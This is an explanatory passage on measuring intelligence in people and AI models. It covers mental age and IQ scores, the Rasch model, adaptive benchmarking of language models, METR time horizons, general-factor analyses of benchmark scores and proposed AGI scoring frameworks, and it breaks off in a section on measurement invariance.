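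The 1905 scale had 30 tests in rough order of difficulty. In 1908 Binet and Simon grouped the tests by age, and the 1911 version had 54 tests running from age three to adulthood. Three-year-olds had to point to their nose, eyes and mouth, five-year-olds had to count four coins, eight-year-olds had to count backwards from 20, and adults had to give three differences between a president and a king.

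Binet tried the tests on about 200 children and assigned each test to the age at which roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of children passed it. He discarded any test whose pass rate barely rose with age. A child's mental age is the age level they reach, so a nine-year-old who gets as far as a typical seven-year-old has a mental age of seven.

Some of Binet's placements were wrong by a year or two. On his scale, the average five-year-old had a mental age of nearly six, and the average twelve-year-old about eleven. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, corrected this in his 1916 revision, the first Stanford-Binet. He tested about 1,000 schoolchildren who were within two months of a birthday. Then, over three rounds of adjustment, he moved tests to higher or lower age levels and changed the pass marks until the median child at each age had a mental age equal to their real one.

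Terman's scale has six tests at each level from age three to age ten, and each test is worth two months of mental age. Suppose a six-year-old girl passes everything up to the seven-year level, three tests at the eight-year level and one at the nine-year level. Her mental age is 7 years + 6 months + 2 months, or 7 years and 8 months. She failed three eight-year tests but passed a nine-year one, so the levels only approximate the order of difficulty for a particular child.

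### Why publishers dropped the ratio IQ

A mental age of 7 years and 8 months is impressive at six and ordinary at seven and a half. In 1912 the psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, which gives the original intelligence quotient:

ratio IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

For the six-year-old girl, this is 100 × 92 months ÷ 72 months, or 128.

Children don't develop at a steady rate, so ratio IQs are inconsistent across ages. Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin for users of the fifth edition, gives this inconsistency as the main reason publishers changed the score. As an example with invented figures, suppose that mental ages have a standard deviation of 1 year among six-year-olds and 1.5 years among twelve-year-olds. A child one standard deviation ahead then has a ratio IQ of 117 at six and 113 at twelve, despite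 being ahead of the same share of classmates at both ages.

The ratio makes no sense for adults. Ordinary adults on Terman's scale had mental ages of about 15 to 17 because average performance stops rising, so a typical 48-year-old with a mental age of 16 would have a ratio IQ of 33.

David Wechsler's tests avoided both problems by comparing people with others their age, using the standard scores that modern batteries report. The Stanford-Binet kept the ratio for longer. Its 1960 edition, Form L-M, adjusted the ratio separately at each age to give a standard deviation of about 16. Specialists in gifted children then found far more very high scores than would be expected from a normal curve. In the conversion table that Ruf reprints, a score of 145 on Form L-M corresponds to 122 to 133 on the fifth edition. Ruf suggests that the IQ of nearly 200 often attributed to Einstein must be an estimated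 ratio IQ.

Ratio and standard scores describe different things. A ratio IQ expresses how far a child is ahead in years of development, while a standard score expresses how rare the child's performance is. The fifth edition reports standard scores for most purposes, but it also has a "change-sensitive score" that puts people and items on one scale of absolute difficulty. The average ten-year-old scores 500. These are some of the tasks on the scale, from the table in Ruf's bulletin:

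| Score | Average age at this score | Task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 435 | 2 years 3 months | Repeat a two-word sentence |
| 455 | 3 years 8 months | Tap two blocks in the right order |
| 480 | 6 years 1 month | Say what is absurd in a picture of an envelope |
| 495 | 8 years 8 months | Count the blocks in a three-dimensional model |
| 510 | 16 years 2 months | Solve a word problem about measuring out water |
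| 530 | Over 21 | Define a difficult word |

The same table shows why a year of mental age was a poor unit. The average score rises 10 points between the ages of four and five, but only 5 points between 12 years 9 months and 16 years 2 months.

### How the fifth edition chooses a starting level

The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet begins with two routing subtests, so that the examiner doesn't have to start everyone at the bottom of the scale and spend most of the session on questions that are too easy. According to HMH's *Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales*, the result on Nonverbal Fluid Reasoning determines where the person starts in the book of nonverbal items, and the result on Verbal Knowledge, which relies heavily on vocabulary, determines the starting level in the verbal book. The other eight subtests consist of short blocks of items at different levels. *Improving IQ measurement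 in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* reports five or six blocks per subtest, with three to six items in each.

Routing saves time because vocabulary is a fair guide to how people will do on other verbal tasks. This may not be true of language models. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls it absurd to estimate a machine's intelligence from its vocabulary, since the designer determines that vocabulary completely. This overstates the designer's control, because a designer doesn't choose which words a language model learns to define well, but vocabulary is still a poor basis for routing these models. Gemini Nano, the small model from the Wechsler study, defined words poorly but repeated digits well, so an examiner who used its vocabulary to choose a starting level would have started it much too low on a digit task.

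No published study appears to have given a language model the Stanford-Binet. The closest is the WAIS-IV study by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a commentator's web page, once stated that the format of the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests ruled out text-only models, a claim marked as out of date in a note added in December 2022. Multimodal models can now take the picture items, but they still can't tap blocks or look under a cup for a toy car, and even the verbal half of the battery includes tasks with objects.

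### From age levels to the Rasch model

Binet's ladder becomes a formula once each person's level and each item's level are numbers on the same scale, called ability and difficulty. The chance of a correct answer, P, should be one half when ability equals difficulty. It should approach 1 as ability pulls ahead, and 0 as it falls behind. The simplest way to get this is to make the logarithm of the odds equal to the gap between the two numbers:

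ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

Solving for P gives the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Item response theory is a family of models that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The change-sensitive scores in the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet come from one of these models, the Rasch model.

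Under the formula, Binet's pass mark was a convention. A test-taker has a 75% chance of passing an item when their ability exceeds its difficulty by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. Placing each item where 75% pass instead of 50% would therefore raise every item by about 1.1 units without changing their order. The formula depends on the strong assumptions that a single ability underlies all the items and that every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply.

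Statisticians measure how much an answer reveals about ability with Fisher information, which is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the answer. In the Rasch model the slope and the variance both equal P(1 − P), so:

information = P(1 − P)

For a test-taker with an ability of 1, the probability of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly is P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, and the information is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. An item of difficulty 1 matches the test-taker's ability, so P is 0.5 and the information is 0.25, the maximum. On an item of difficulty 4, P is only 0.05 and the information drops to 0.045, because a wrong answer is almost certain.

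Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 ÷ √(total information). To reach a standard error of 0.3, the tester needs total information of about 11.1. That takes 45 perfectly matched items, 57 items that are one unit too easy, or 246 items that are three units too hard.

### How an adaptive test chooses items and when it stops

A computerised adaptive test repeats the routing decision after every answer. The program usually starts by assuming an ability of 0 and presents an item of about that difficulty. It then updates the estimate and presents the unused item that gives the most information at the new value.

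If abilities are assumed to follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a correct answer to an item of difficulty 0 raises the program's estimate to about 0.41, and a wrong answer lowers it to about −0.41. The next item should have a difficulty close to the new estimate. The steps shrink as answers accumulate. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the usual stopping rule, which ends the test once the standard error falls below a preset threshold.

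Adaptive testing requires an estimate of every item's difficulty in advance. For the Stanford-Binet, these estimates came from people's answers. Researchers who test AI models generally make new estimates from the answers of many earlier models.

### How many items adaptive testing saves

The fullest results come from Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They took the answers of more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and covered five benchmarks. They estimated the item properties from 90% of the models and simulated adaptive tests on the rest. Their system, ATLAS, uses a longer formula than Rasch's:

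P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak model gets it right. For a question with four options, c might be about 0.25. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items to avoid overusing the same few. It gives each model between 30 and 500 items.

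ATLAS needed an average of 41 items on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the full benchmark by an average of 0.157, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3. The table compares ATLAS at its strictest stopping threshold, a standard error of 0.1, with a test of 100 random items. The accuracy columns show the average error in predicting a model's percentage of correct answers on the full benchmark.

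| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |

Most of the reduction from 5,600 questions to 41 doesn't depend on adaptive testing. If only a model's percentage score is needed, 100 questions picked at random work about as well. Adaptive selection is still useful because it cuts the 100 to between 41 and 70 and gives better ability estimates.

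The stopping rule also seems to understate the error. If errors follow a normal curve, a standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08. The actual averages on HellaSwag and WinoGrande were nearly twice that, so the fitted curves probably don't describe the models' answers as well as the calculation assumes.

Ability estimates can separate models that have the same percentage score. Li and colleagues describe two models that both answered 83.3% of WinoGrande correctly but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder questions, which count for more in this set because they have higher discrimination. The two would have tied under the plain Rasch model, where the estimate depends only on the number of correct answers when everyone takes the same items. Ranking models by ability was also more stable than ranking them by accuracy.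 When the researchers split WinoGrande into random halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.981 for ability and 0.943 for accuracy.

Item difficulties estimated from old models don't fit new models quite as well. On ARC, a science benchmark, Li and colleagues estimated difficulties from models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later models. At the strictest threshold, the average ability error rose from 0.084 to 0.126. It rose only to 0.091 when they held out a whole family of models with a different internal design. All the models came from a public leaderboard, and the newest systems would need harder questions.

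*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also chooses items to suit each model, but Li and colleagues note that it is designed for models still in training and that its item properties come from only 102 models. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) also takes into account the length of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which usually gave a better estimate from the same number of items. Like the ATLAS study, it judged accuracy against the estimate from the full set of items. The reported errors therefore measure how far the shorter test's estimate differs from the full test's, and they would stay small even if the full benchmark measured the wrong thing.

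The number of test-takers is a harder limit, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and many public models are variants of one another. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) gets more information from each model by using the probability it gives to an answer as well as whether the answer was right. It also cites recent work on how small samples of models affect estimates of abilities and item parameters.

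### Two scales for current models

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute, collects models' scores on many benchmarks and fits a Rasch-type curve, in which a model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark also has its own slope, which works like the discrimination parameter in ATLAS. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but a model's scores on two benchmarks show how their difficulties compare, and enough of these overlaps let Epoch place all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

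Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the OpenAI model of that name a score of 167. These scores are not IQs, though they look similar. The scale has no human norm sample and no average of 100, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, takes its difficulties from people. It uses tasks mainly from software engineering and related technical work, and measures or estimates how long a skilled human needs for each one. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

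P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (log of the model's horizon − log of the human time)))

The model's time horizon is the human time at which P is one half. It measures how long the task takes a person, and the model may take far less time or more. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was running out of suitable tasks and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

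Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length, a figure invented for this example. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the model succeeds with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. On a four-hour task, its probability of success is 23%. If METR required 80% success instead of 50%, the model's horizon would be about 12 minutes. The choice of pass mark affects the result, as it did for Binet, but the effect is easier to see here because the result is in minutes.

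### Where the comparison with mental age breaks down

METR's time horizon is the closest modern counterpart to mental age. In both, human performance sets the difficulty levels, and the score is how far up those levels the test-taker gets. This makes them easy to understand, and they can track progress without a norm sample of other test-takers. Both can be misread in the same way, because a model with a one-hour horizon is not equivalent to a professional with an hour to spare, just as a nine-year-old with a mental age of twelve is not equivalent to a twelve-year-old.

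Stern divided mental age by chronological age, which can't be done for a model because it has no age. A bigger problem is that a model may not pass the levels in order. A mental age is informative because a child who passes the ten-year tests can nearly always pass the five-year ones. Binet put repeating seven digits at the fifteen-year level, and Terman put repeating three digits backwards at the seven-year level. Gemini Nano could repeat nine digits forwards but only three backwards. Its mental age would be at least 15 on the first task and about seven on the second, so an average would be wrong for both.

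Picture tests show a similar mismatch. GPT-4o had one of the highest verbal scores in the Wechsler study but did badly at naming what was missing from a picture. Terman placed a task of this kind at the six-year level. His pictures were easier than Wechsler's, so GPT-4o might have passed them, but few adults who define words that well would have such trouble with either set. Newer models do better on visual tests, which narrows this gap but does not show that tasks now increase in difficulty in the same order for models as for people.

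METR's curves allow for human time to be an imperfect predictor of which tasks a model passes. If it were perfect, the model would pass every task below its horizon and fail every task above it. The model in the example fails nearly a quarter of 15-minute tasks, and the slope doesn't show which ones. Epoch's index doesn't depend on the human order, because Epoch estimates task difficulty from the models' own results. But this removes the connection to human performance, and the index still reduces an uneven profile to one number.

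Adaptive testing makes it harder to notice when a model fails easier items but passes harder ones. The program skips items rated far too easy for the model, since a correct answer would add almost no information. If a model can solve university problems but fails some questions meant for six-year-olds, the program may never present the ones it fails. Estimating difficulty from other models' results helps as long as the new model fails on the same kinds of items. A tester who can't assume that should add some items at random from the whole range of difficulty and check how often the model fails those it was almost certain to pass.

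## Whether subtest scores may be added into one figure

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon each summarize a model's performance in one number, as a Full Scale IQ does for a person. The total on an intelligence test is useful because people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. The sum of unrelated measures, such as someone's shoe size and vocabulary score, wouldn't measure anything.

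Human ability tests correlate positively with one another, even when they have little obvious in common. People with better verbal skills, for example, tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster processing. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

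### How a general factor comes out of the correlations

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one general intelligence, which he called g, explains why the tests correlate. The invented correlations below show how factor analysis derives a general factor from a table of correlations.

| | Vocabulary | Similarities | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | 0.70 | | |
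| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 0.49 | |
| Matrix Reasoning | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Suppose each score combines the general factor with something specific to that subtest. A subtest's loading is its correlation with the general factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two subtests correlate only through the general factor:

correlation = loading of first subtest × loading of second subtest

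To find the loading of Vocabulary, multiply its correlations with Arithmetic and Matrix Reasoning, then divide by the correlation between those two. The other loadings cancel out:

(loading of Vocabulary)² = 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

The loading is therefore 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for Arithmetic and 0.6 for Matrix Reasoning. The correlations of Similarities with those two subtests give Similarities a loading of 0.7.

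A subtest's squared loading is the share of its variance that the general factor accounts for. The four shares are 64%, 49%, 49% and 36%, which average about 50%. In real human data, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

The statistical case for reporting a Full Scale IQ is that the total reflects the general factor better than any single subtest does. When the scores are added, their general parts build up while their specific parts partly cancel. If each of the four scores has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of their sum is 4 plus twice the sum of the six correlations, which is 10.14. The general factor contributes (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6)², or 7.84, which is 77% of the total's variance.

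One correlation in the table is higher than a single factor predicts. The loadings of Vocabulary and Similarities give 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, but the table has 0.70. These two subtests must share something that the others lack, presumably verbal ability, so a single factor is not enough even for four subtests.

### Broad and narrow abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory deals with these leftover correlations by arranging abilities in three levels. The top level is the general factor. The second consists of broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing, processing speed, and reading and writing. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning, which form the third level. The theory is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies established the three levels. Simpson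 and Twardy used a version with ten broad abilities in their plan for a machine battery, and a more recent version has about 16.

Psychologists disagree about whether the general factor corresponds to anything in the mind. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the scores to correlate. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can appear without such a capacity. If every test draws on many small processes, and any two tests share some of them, all the correlations will be positive, which is enough to produce a general factor. Even if Thomson is right, the total can still be useful. According to Krakauer, g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and the general factors from different test batteries correlate above 0.95.

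### A general factor across language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a test-taker. They downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face in March 2024, then removed near-copies and models no longer on the site, which left 591. Two larger samples, with looser rules about what counts as a copy, gave very similar results.

They used 12 tests, built from existing AI benchmarks, and assigned each to one of four broad CHC abilities:

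- Fluid reasoning: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a scene) and two tests of mathematical word problems.
- Domain-specific knowledge: questions on law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous subjects.
- Reading and writing: passages on European and American history, and WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence by working out what it refers to).
- Quantitative knowledge: three sets of mathematics questions.

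Every correlation was positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the scores and 94% of the variance in a total score. The total-score figure was 77% in the invented example, and in humans it is usually in the mid to high 80s.

Ilić and Gignac's planned analysis did not find the four broad abilities. It gave negative variances for two of them, and a variance cannot be negative, so they tried other structures. The one that fitted had a general factor and a single weaker factor combining knowledge with reading. Since they found this structure by searching, other researchers would need to confirm it on new data.

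The design of the tests partly explains the high average correlation. Some have thousands of items, far more than a person could complete without tiring, so chance affects the scores less. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 items or fewer, the average fell to 0.63. All the tests also use text, which narrows the range of tasks. But people's scores on the verbal Wechsler subtests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow range doesn't fully explain the high average either.

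Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they can't tell whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. An intelligence test is supposed to present new problems, while an achievement test measures what someone has already learned. A model may have read a lot of material that resembles the questions, so its score may be closer to a school exam result. After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed testing for the difference by having experts write a new set of IQ tests, which the machine would take without special preparation. The 12 benchmarks can't settle the question because they include no pattern puzzles like Raven's matrices, and two of the three tests of fluid reasoning are school mathematics.

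### Why scores might rise together

The general factor may arise simply because some developers have more computing power and better training data, both of which improve a model at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

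Parameter count explains only a little of the positive manifold by itself. If it affects test scores only through the general factor, holding that count constant would lower the average correlation from 0.73 to about 0.67. However, parameter count is a crude measure of what a developer put into a model. Ilić and Gignac didn't have enough information on the amount and quality of the training data to include them in their analysis.

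The mix of models may also strengthen the correlations between tests. On the American history test, the median score was 79%, but the mean was 65% and the standard deviation was 31 points. This suggests that many models scored near the 25% expected from guessing. If some models can handle multiple-choice questions and others can't, all the multiple-choice tests will correlate strongly, whatever their subjects.

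In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, one dimension accounted for 90% of the variance, and scores on it largely followed release dates. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100. Early models did badly on all five benchmarks and later ones did well, which is enough to produce high correlations between the benchmarks.

Krakauer used four benchmarks to compare models from the same period. The share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven released over the next six months, and 64% for four released after that. He suggests that newer models are becoming more specialised, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recall. That is plausible, but four models are far too few to show it, as he acknowledges.

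Even a strong, well-established general factor would describe how models differ from one another, not how any one of them works. If every model consisted of 12 separate programs, one for each test, and richer companies built better versions of all 12, the scores would correlate strongly and produce a large general factor even though the programs shared nothing. Conversely, 591 identical copies of a system that used one mechanism for every task would all get the same scores, so there would be no correlations and no general factor. To find out whether two abilities depend on the same mechanism, researchers have to study or interfere with a single system. The general factor in people has the same limit, because it also comes from comparing one person with another.

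### A verbal index of 114

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 114 on the verbal index of the WAIS-IV, which is at the 82nd percentile. The index combines three subtest scores, which Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report as 14 on Similarities, 6 on Vocabulary and 19 on Information. A person who scored 13 on all three would get the same index.

Such an uneven profile would be very rare in a person. If two verbal subtests correlate at about 0.57, the difference between a person's scores on them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Gemini's Vocabulary and Information scores differed by 13 points, or nearly five standard deviations.

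The index also depended heavily on the choice of subtests. Gemini scored 19 on the supplementary Comprehension subtest. If the examiners had used it in place of Vocabulary, the sum would have risen from 39 to 52, and the index from 114 to 145. The same swap would change the index much less for most people, because their scores on the two subtests are usually close.

The Vocabulary score itself is hard to interpret. On Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' AIQ benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the correct definition for 95.7% of 184 words, many of them rare. It was evidently much better at recognising definitions than at writing ones that met the Wechsler scoring rules. The index of 114 does not show this difference, which would matter to anyone using the model to write definitions.

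### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to add machine abilities into one figure. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, it draws on CHC theory, which publishers have used since the late 1990s to revise almost all the major individual intelligence tests.

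The framework has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. A system that reaches the required level in all of them scores 100%. The framework describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available and judge the results themselves.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
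| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores in August 2026, so 57% should not be taken as the score of current models.

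The total depends a good deal on whether a system can process images or sound. The visual and auditory domains require one or the other, as do 8 of the 10 points for working memory, so a text-only system can't score above 72%. These tasks account for 12 of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4.

The AGI score is a different kind of total from an IQ. Hendrycks and colleagues include the ten domains because their definition of AGI requires all ten, whether or not models that do well in one also do well in the others. The score therefore measures progress towards a goal and doesn't depend on a general factor. The weights still need a justification, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is only one of many reasonable choices. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage and be badly impaired by "amnesia", so they recommend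 reporting the whole profile along with the total.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting lets speed make up for missing memory. A system that does very well on speed gains 9 points even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. The objection is strong because Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, whereas adding the domain scores treats the domains as interchangeable.

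*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the ten domain scores but penalises imbalance, using a family of averages called generalised means:

generalised mean = (average of each score raised to the power p) raised to the power 1/p

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = ½, low scores count for more, and GPT-5 gets 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any domain is zero, so GPT-5 gets 0%. The proposed measure combines the results over a range of p and gives GPT-5 about 24%. It reflects the idea that a serious gap should lower the total by more than a few points. But the choice of range is no less debatable than the choice of equal weights.

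### Google DeepMind's profile

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Galatzer-Levy, published another framework for measuring progress towards AGI. It also divides general intelligence into ten parts, but draws more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. A summary by Enterprise DNA lists eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them (problem-solving and social cognition). Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting distractions.

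The two lists share memory, reasoning and perception but differ in emphasis. Hendrycks and colleagues give 30% of the total to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, none of which is a separate faculty on DeepMind's list. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, while the closest task in the Hendrycks framework, working out what someone else believes, is worth 2% of the total.

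According to the newsletter arxiviq, DeepMind's framework uses a three-stage procedure that compares a system with a demographically representative sample of people and produces a profile across the faculties. A profile doesn't require deciding how much weight each faculty should have, and a measured human sample is a firmer standard than an evaluator's idea of a well-educated adult. The tests still needed work, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build them.

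### The argument against a single line

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that no choice of domains and weights would solve the problem. The paper criticizes the common picture of a line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and treats intelligence as more general if it works for a wider range of goals and environments. The number of possible goals and environments is vast, and there is no natural way to divide them into types or decide how much each type should count. So for any formula that produces a single score, there is another that is about as plausible and produces a very different score. GPT-5's scores of 57%, 49%, 24% and 0% are an example, since all four come from the same ten numbers.

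Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using human abilities as the standard. People learn languages easily but are slow at arithmetic and have very limited working memory. A list of tasks based on human life will favour what people happen to be good at. They call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make.

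Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Besold, don't accept a high score on a human test as evidence of a system's other abilities. They also don't accept a ridiculous mistake as proof that a system lacks intelligence. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that people don't notice so that an image classifier mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this error to an optical illusion, which nobody takes as proof that humans are unintelligent.

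Their case is weaker where it relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that human abilities correlate poorly. The average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 is evidence against that claim. They also grant that a single scale loses a lot of information only if the abilities correlate weakly. Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 suggests that ranking language models on text benchmarks by one number loses fairly little information.

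Some of the strange differences between scores may also be temporary. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave Gemini models the same kind of balance-scale problem in words and in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 62% right in words and 28% in pictures, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97% in both. Those scores are so close to the maximum that harder problems might still reveal a difference.

A single figure also causes no trouble when one system is at least as good as another at everything. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it comes out ahead under any set of positive weights. Comparing a model with a person is harder because each may be better at something. GPT-4o's verbal and perceptual indices, 141 and 58, average 99.5, almost exactly the average person's score. Its total is 108 if verbal ability counts for 60% and 91 if it counts for 40%. A person who scores 100 on both indices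 has a total of 100 with any weights.

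## What a score normed on humans means for a machine

A weighted total is only as meaningful as the scores in it. GPT-4o's working-memory index of 150 follows correctly from the tables in the Wechsler manual, but those tables are based on people's scores. A machine might earn the same points with a simple trick, or with an ability other than the one the subtest is named for. The norms are also based on few people at such extreme scores, and the machine may have seen the questions before.

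### A student program with an average IQ

In *A challenge to Watson* (2011), Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have machines like Watson take a new set of IQ tests. The challenge had two levels. At the first level, programmers could give the computer data and add algorithms for organising it afterwards. At the second, they had to supply every algorithm in advance, and only a machine that passed at this level would count as truly intelligent. Detterman doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon.

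Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that someone already had, in an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) describe the resulting program in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. It was about 960 lines long and averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests.

The program looks for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then tries a fixed set of rules. For a number series, it checks whether the terms rise by a constant amount, multiply by a constant factor or follow some other familiar pattern. In the series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, each term from the third onwards is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the next is 32. Other questions ask for letters that finish one word and start another, such as "re" between "wi" and "nt" (wire, rent). The program finds these by searching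 a list of 25,143 words. It couldn't take picture questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing, which is a quarter of a point for a question with four options.

The program's average of 96 is less impressive than it seems. Eight of the twelve tests came from one author, the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged 105.5 on those. It averaged only 78 on the other four, with scores as low as 59. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on tests that relied on general knowledge or language. They also had to retype most of the questions in a format the program could read. None of the twelve was a Wechsler or Stanford-Binet test, and a program like this would have no way to answer a comprehension question such as why people bathe.

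Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a century of refinement has specialised IQ tests for people. They don't claim that the program was intelligent. Detterman's experts could have written a battery that the program would fail, but programmers would then improve the program, and the experts would have to find harder questions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to the CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites ask visitors to read to prove they are human. A test made of questions chosen because current machines fail them can tell machines from people, but it doesn't necessarily measure intelligence.

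Basing the questions on a mathematical theory doesn't solve the problem either. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo helped design the C-test, a set of series in which an item's difficulty was roughly the number of instructions, from 7 to 14, in the shortest program that could generate the series. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests, so the C-test seemed to measure something important, but the student program then did slightly better on it than people.

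The case against IQ tests is weaker when the machine wasn't built for the test. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains how developers who know what kinds of task a test contains can work out a general solution to each kind and program it in. The program's score then reflects its developers' reasoning. Detterman's second level makes this harder, and language models come closer to meeting it than the student program did, because they learn from large amounts of general text and their developers don't write a rule for each type of puzzle. A score of 100 from such a model is better evidence of broad ability than the same score from 960 lines of special-purpose code, but a tester has to know how the system was made to tell the two apart.

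### Measurement invariance and digit span

Even a machine that nobody prepared for a test may answer its items in a different way from people. Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing groups, called measurement invariance. For every answer and every level of ability, it requires that:

P(answer given ability, human) = P(answer given ability, machine)

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith. The definition allows one group to be more able than the other, but a person and a machine with equal ability must have the same chance of getting an item right.

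A common way to check invariance is to assume that each item's score depends on ability in a straight line:

item score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

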